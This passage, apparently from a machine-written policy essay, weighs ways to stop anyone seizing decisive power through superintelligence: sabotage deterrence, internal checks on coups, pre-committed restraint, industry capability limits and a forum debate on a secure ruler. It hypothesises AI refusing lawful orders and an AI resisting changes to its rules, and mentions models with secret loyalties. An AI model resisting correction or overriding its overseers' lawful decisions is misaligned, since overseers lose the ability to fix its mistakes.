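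Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also argue that a threat does not have to be precise. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would provoke a nuclear response, and no country has tested the threshold. Even a rival that ignored the threats would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow it down.

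They are probably right that a country which expected to become powerless would consider sabotage whatever the official doctrine was. That doesn't show that announcing the threat would make an attack less likely. The proposal also depends on several uncertain steps, to which Delaney gives rough probabilities, taking the United States as the leader:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 per cent).
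- If so, China's sabotage delays American AI by at least six months (60 per cent).
- If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent).

These figures multiply to about 25 per cent. They are one researcher's guesses, and a six-month delay would not necessarily prevent domination.

Some researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, want to make countries harder to attack. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI, stay close in capability, and protect their infrastructure. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends a more resilient AI industry instead of an all-out race.

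Protecting a data centre also makes it harder to stop if its owner tries to dominate everyone else. Whether this matters depends on how AI develops. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no country could suddenly disarm another. But if a lead of a few months could be decisive, protecting the leader's data centres might remove the last chance to stop it.

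### Checks inside governments and companies

Foreign sabotage would do little to stop a domestic coup, which might need no better AI than the government already had. Such coups have often failed because people refused to take part. In April 1961, four retired French generals seized Algiers to keep Algeria French. De Gaulle appealed to the soldiers by radio and television, many conscripts refused to follow the plotters, and the coup collapsed within days.

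An army of AI systems would refuse to help someone seize power illegally only if its developers had trained it to. Forethought's report on coups recommends this training, along with checking models for secret loyalties. A government could also buy its military AI from several companies, so that no single supplier could disable or control all of it. A company could require several people to approve changes to its most capable models and keep records that no executive could erase.

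Such checks work best when they are independent. If a plot has to get past five independent checks, each with an even chance of stopping it, its chance of success is about 3 per cent (0.5⁵). But if one person can switch off all five, that chance may be close to 100 per cent. The checks don't have to be nearly perfect to deter. In the earlier example of a ruler deciding whether to attempt domination, cutting the chance of success from 50 to 40 per cent was enough to make the attempt not worth the risk.

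The best objection to relying on checks against a coup is that the people most likely to attempt one control the checks. A president can dismiss officials, and a chief executive can order engineers to train a version of the model that doesn't refuse. A rule that covers only the public version of a model would therefore be nearly useless. An AI could also mistake a lawful order for part of a coup and, by refusing it, paralyse a government in an emergency.

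The checks are still useful despite both problems. A chief executive who has to remove several checks must involve more people and leave more evidence, which gives courts, colleagues or the legislature a chance to intervene. But the checks have to be in place before the attempt begins, because a successful plotter could abolish them.

### Accepting limits in advance

In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist G. John Ikenberry compared the settlements after 1815, 1919 and 1945 to explain why the winners of some major wars have deliberately limited their own power. A victor is strongest just after the war and can expect its lead to shrink. If it accepts rules that bind it too, it gives up some immediate gains, but weaker states have less to fear and are more willing to cooperate. The victor therefore spends less on enforcement and may keep a favourable order after its lead has gone.

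Ikenberry's main example is the United States after 1945, which joined alliances and international institutions that gave its partners some influence over its decisions. He thinks democracies can make promises of restraint more credibly because foreigners can watch their politics and lobby their officials.

These limits did not always restrain the United States, which helped to overthrow governments in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954 and invaded Iraq in 2003 without the Security Council's authorisation. It also needed allies against the Soviet Union, which may explain much of its restraint. A leader in AI that could replace other countries' workers and soldiers would need less cooperation, and one that expected its lead to last forever would have no future weakness to insure against. Ikenberry's argument is therefore strongest for a country or company that is still seeking a lead.

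Promises made at that stage may not last beyond it. Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say before gaining a decisive advantage that would bind it afterwards, because other countries could no longer put pressure on it. Building the promise into the AI might be an exception. Its developers could train it never to help overthrow a foreign government, and to block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. The promise might then hold even after the leader no longer depends on other people. But an AI that resists changes to its rules would also resist attempts to correct mistakes in them, and Delaney thinks the United States may be unwilling to bind itself so tightly.

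AI companies have recently proposed a milder limit. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* described how Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took employees through three industry proposals for slowing progress, and how hard it would be to get every leading developer to agree. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 23 November 2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki wanted shared limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Better models have lower perplexity. For example, a model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8.

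A week later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, asked companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability (reported in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Altman and Brockman wrote that even perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control of its future.

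Perplexity would be an imperfect basis for such limits. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, could make a model much better at hacking or planning without making it much better at predicting text. A limit on perplexity alone might push companies towards reinforcement learning.

Even a perfect measure would limit only how capable the AI was, not who controlled it. Humanity could keep control of its future in the sense that people gave the orders, even if only five people gave them. A shared limit would still help by keeping competitors close in capability, so that none could easily overpower the others. But that closeness would also mean a company gained more by secretly breaking the limit, and outsiders cannot yet test the strongest internal models.

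Agreeing on limits also carries a legal risk. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

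A company can generally slow down by itself without breaking antitrust law, but it risks losing its lead to a less careful competitor. If it instead agrees with competitors to slow down together, it may be sued, and successful private plaintiffs in American antitrust cases can recover three times their losses. The suit may well fail if the companies only supported a policy in public, since that is not an agreement. Even then, the companies that considered restraint would quickly face legal costs. A law that imposed the same limits on every developer would largely avoid the problem.

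### What a secure ruler would do

If all of this failed, the world would depend on the character of whoever won. Two forum writers, Seth Herd and cousin_it, debated in 2026 how bad that would be. Herd's *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* argues that most people have more goodwill than malice, and that a ruler with an obedient superintelligence would probably treat people well.

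On this view, past rulers were cruel mostly because they were afraid, greedy or badly informed. A ruler who fears overthrow, or a trial if he leaves office, has reasons to keep power by force. Officials also lie to such rulers. In the late 1950s a Soviet regional party chief promised to triple meat production, then had so many animals slaughtered that production later collapsed. Herd thinks a superintelligent adviser would prevent mistakes like this, and that a completely secure ruler would have no rivals to fear.

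Generosity would also take only a small share of a ruler's wealth. If AI made the world economy a thousand times larger, a ruler who gave away 1 per cent of output would be sharing ten times what the world produces now. Herd gives a 90 to 99 per cent chance of a good or very good outcome, and a 1 to 10 per cent chance that the ruler would be a truly horrible person with truly horrible results.

cousin_it replies that rulers have usually treated people worse when those people had less power over them. Leopold II governed Belgians fairly well while his agents were terrorising the Congolese, which is a useful comparison because the ruler was the same in both places. Herd would answer that Leopold wanted money from rubber, and that a ruler with superintelligence would not need anyone's labour. But American settlers did not need the labour of Native Americans either, and they drove them off their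 land. A ruler might also want to impose a religion or an ideology, or might prefer an AI that flatters him. Herd thinks a ruler would have to ask for flattery and would remember asking, but plenty of rulers have surrounded themselves with flatterers on purpose.

The historical evidence in this debate is thin on both sides, since no ruler has ever been completely secure. Herd admits that his evidence for one example, Russian serfdom, came entirely from AI models. One commenter called his argument wishful thinking, because a person who harms others whenever it is profitable is already bad, whether or not he enjoys it. That seems too simple, since many people behave worse under pressure. But removing the pressure might not undo the habits of someone who had spent decades competing for power, and Herd thinks powerful people are somewhat worse than average.

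Even if he is right about generosity, generosity is different from restraint. A ruler who made everyone rich but allowed no elections would still be ruling people without their consent. Restraint requires declining absolute power or giving it up, and good intentions do not guarantee that. In the discussion, Herd agreed that good people might decline to take over even when they could do it without bloodshed, but he expected an AI adviser to change their minds by telling them that the alternative was worse.

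Herd does not think such concentration of power is safe, but he prefers it to giving many people AI that can invent new weapons, because a single vicious person might then cause a catastrophe. cousin_it thinks defences would improve along with the weapons, and that people with some AI of their own could resist oppression. Both would prefer that AI this powerful not be built yet, or that it act on human morality instead of obeying its owner.

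A ruler's values could still matter after they gained a decisive advantage, but other people could no longer do much about them. Voters, company boards and AI developers would have to influence the choice of ruler beforehand, or make sure no single person had control. Suppose 5 per cent of the likely candidates are horrible people. If one candidate takes power alone, the risk of a horrible ruler is 5 per cent. If five candidates share control and need a majority to act, the chance that at least three are horrible is only about 0.1 per cent. This assumes their characters are unrelated and none of them can push the others aside, which ambitious people often try to do.
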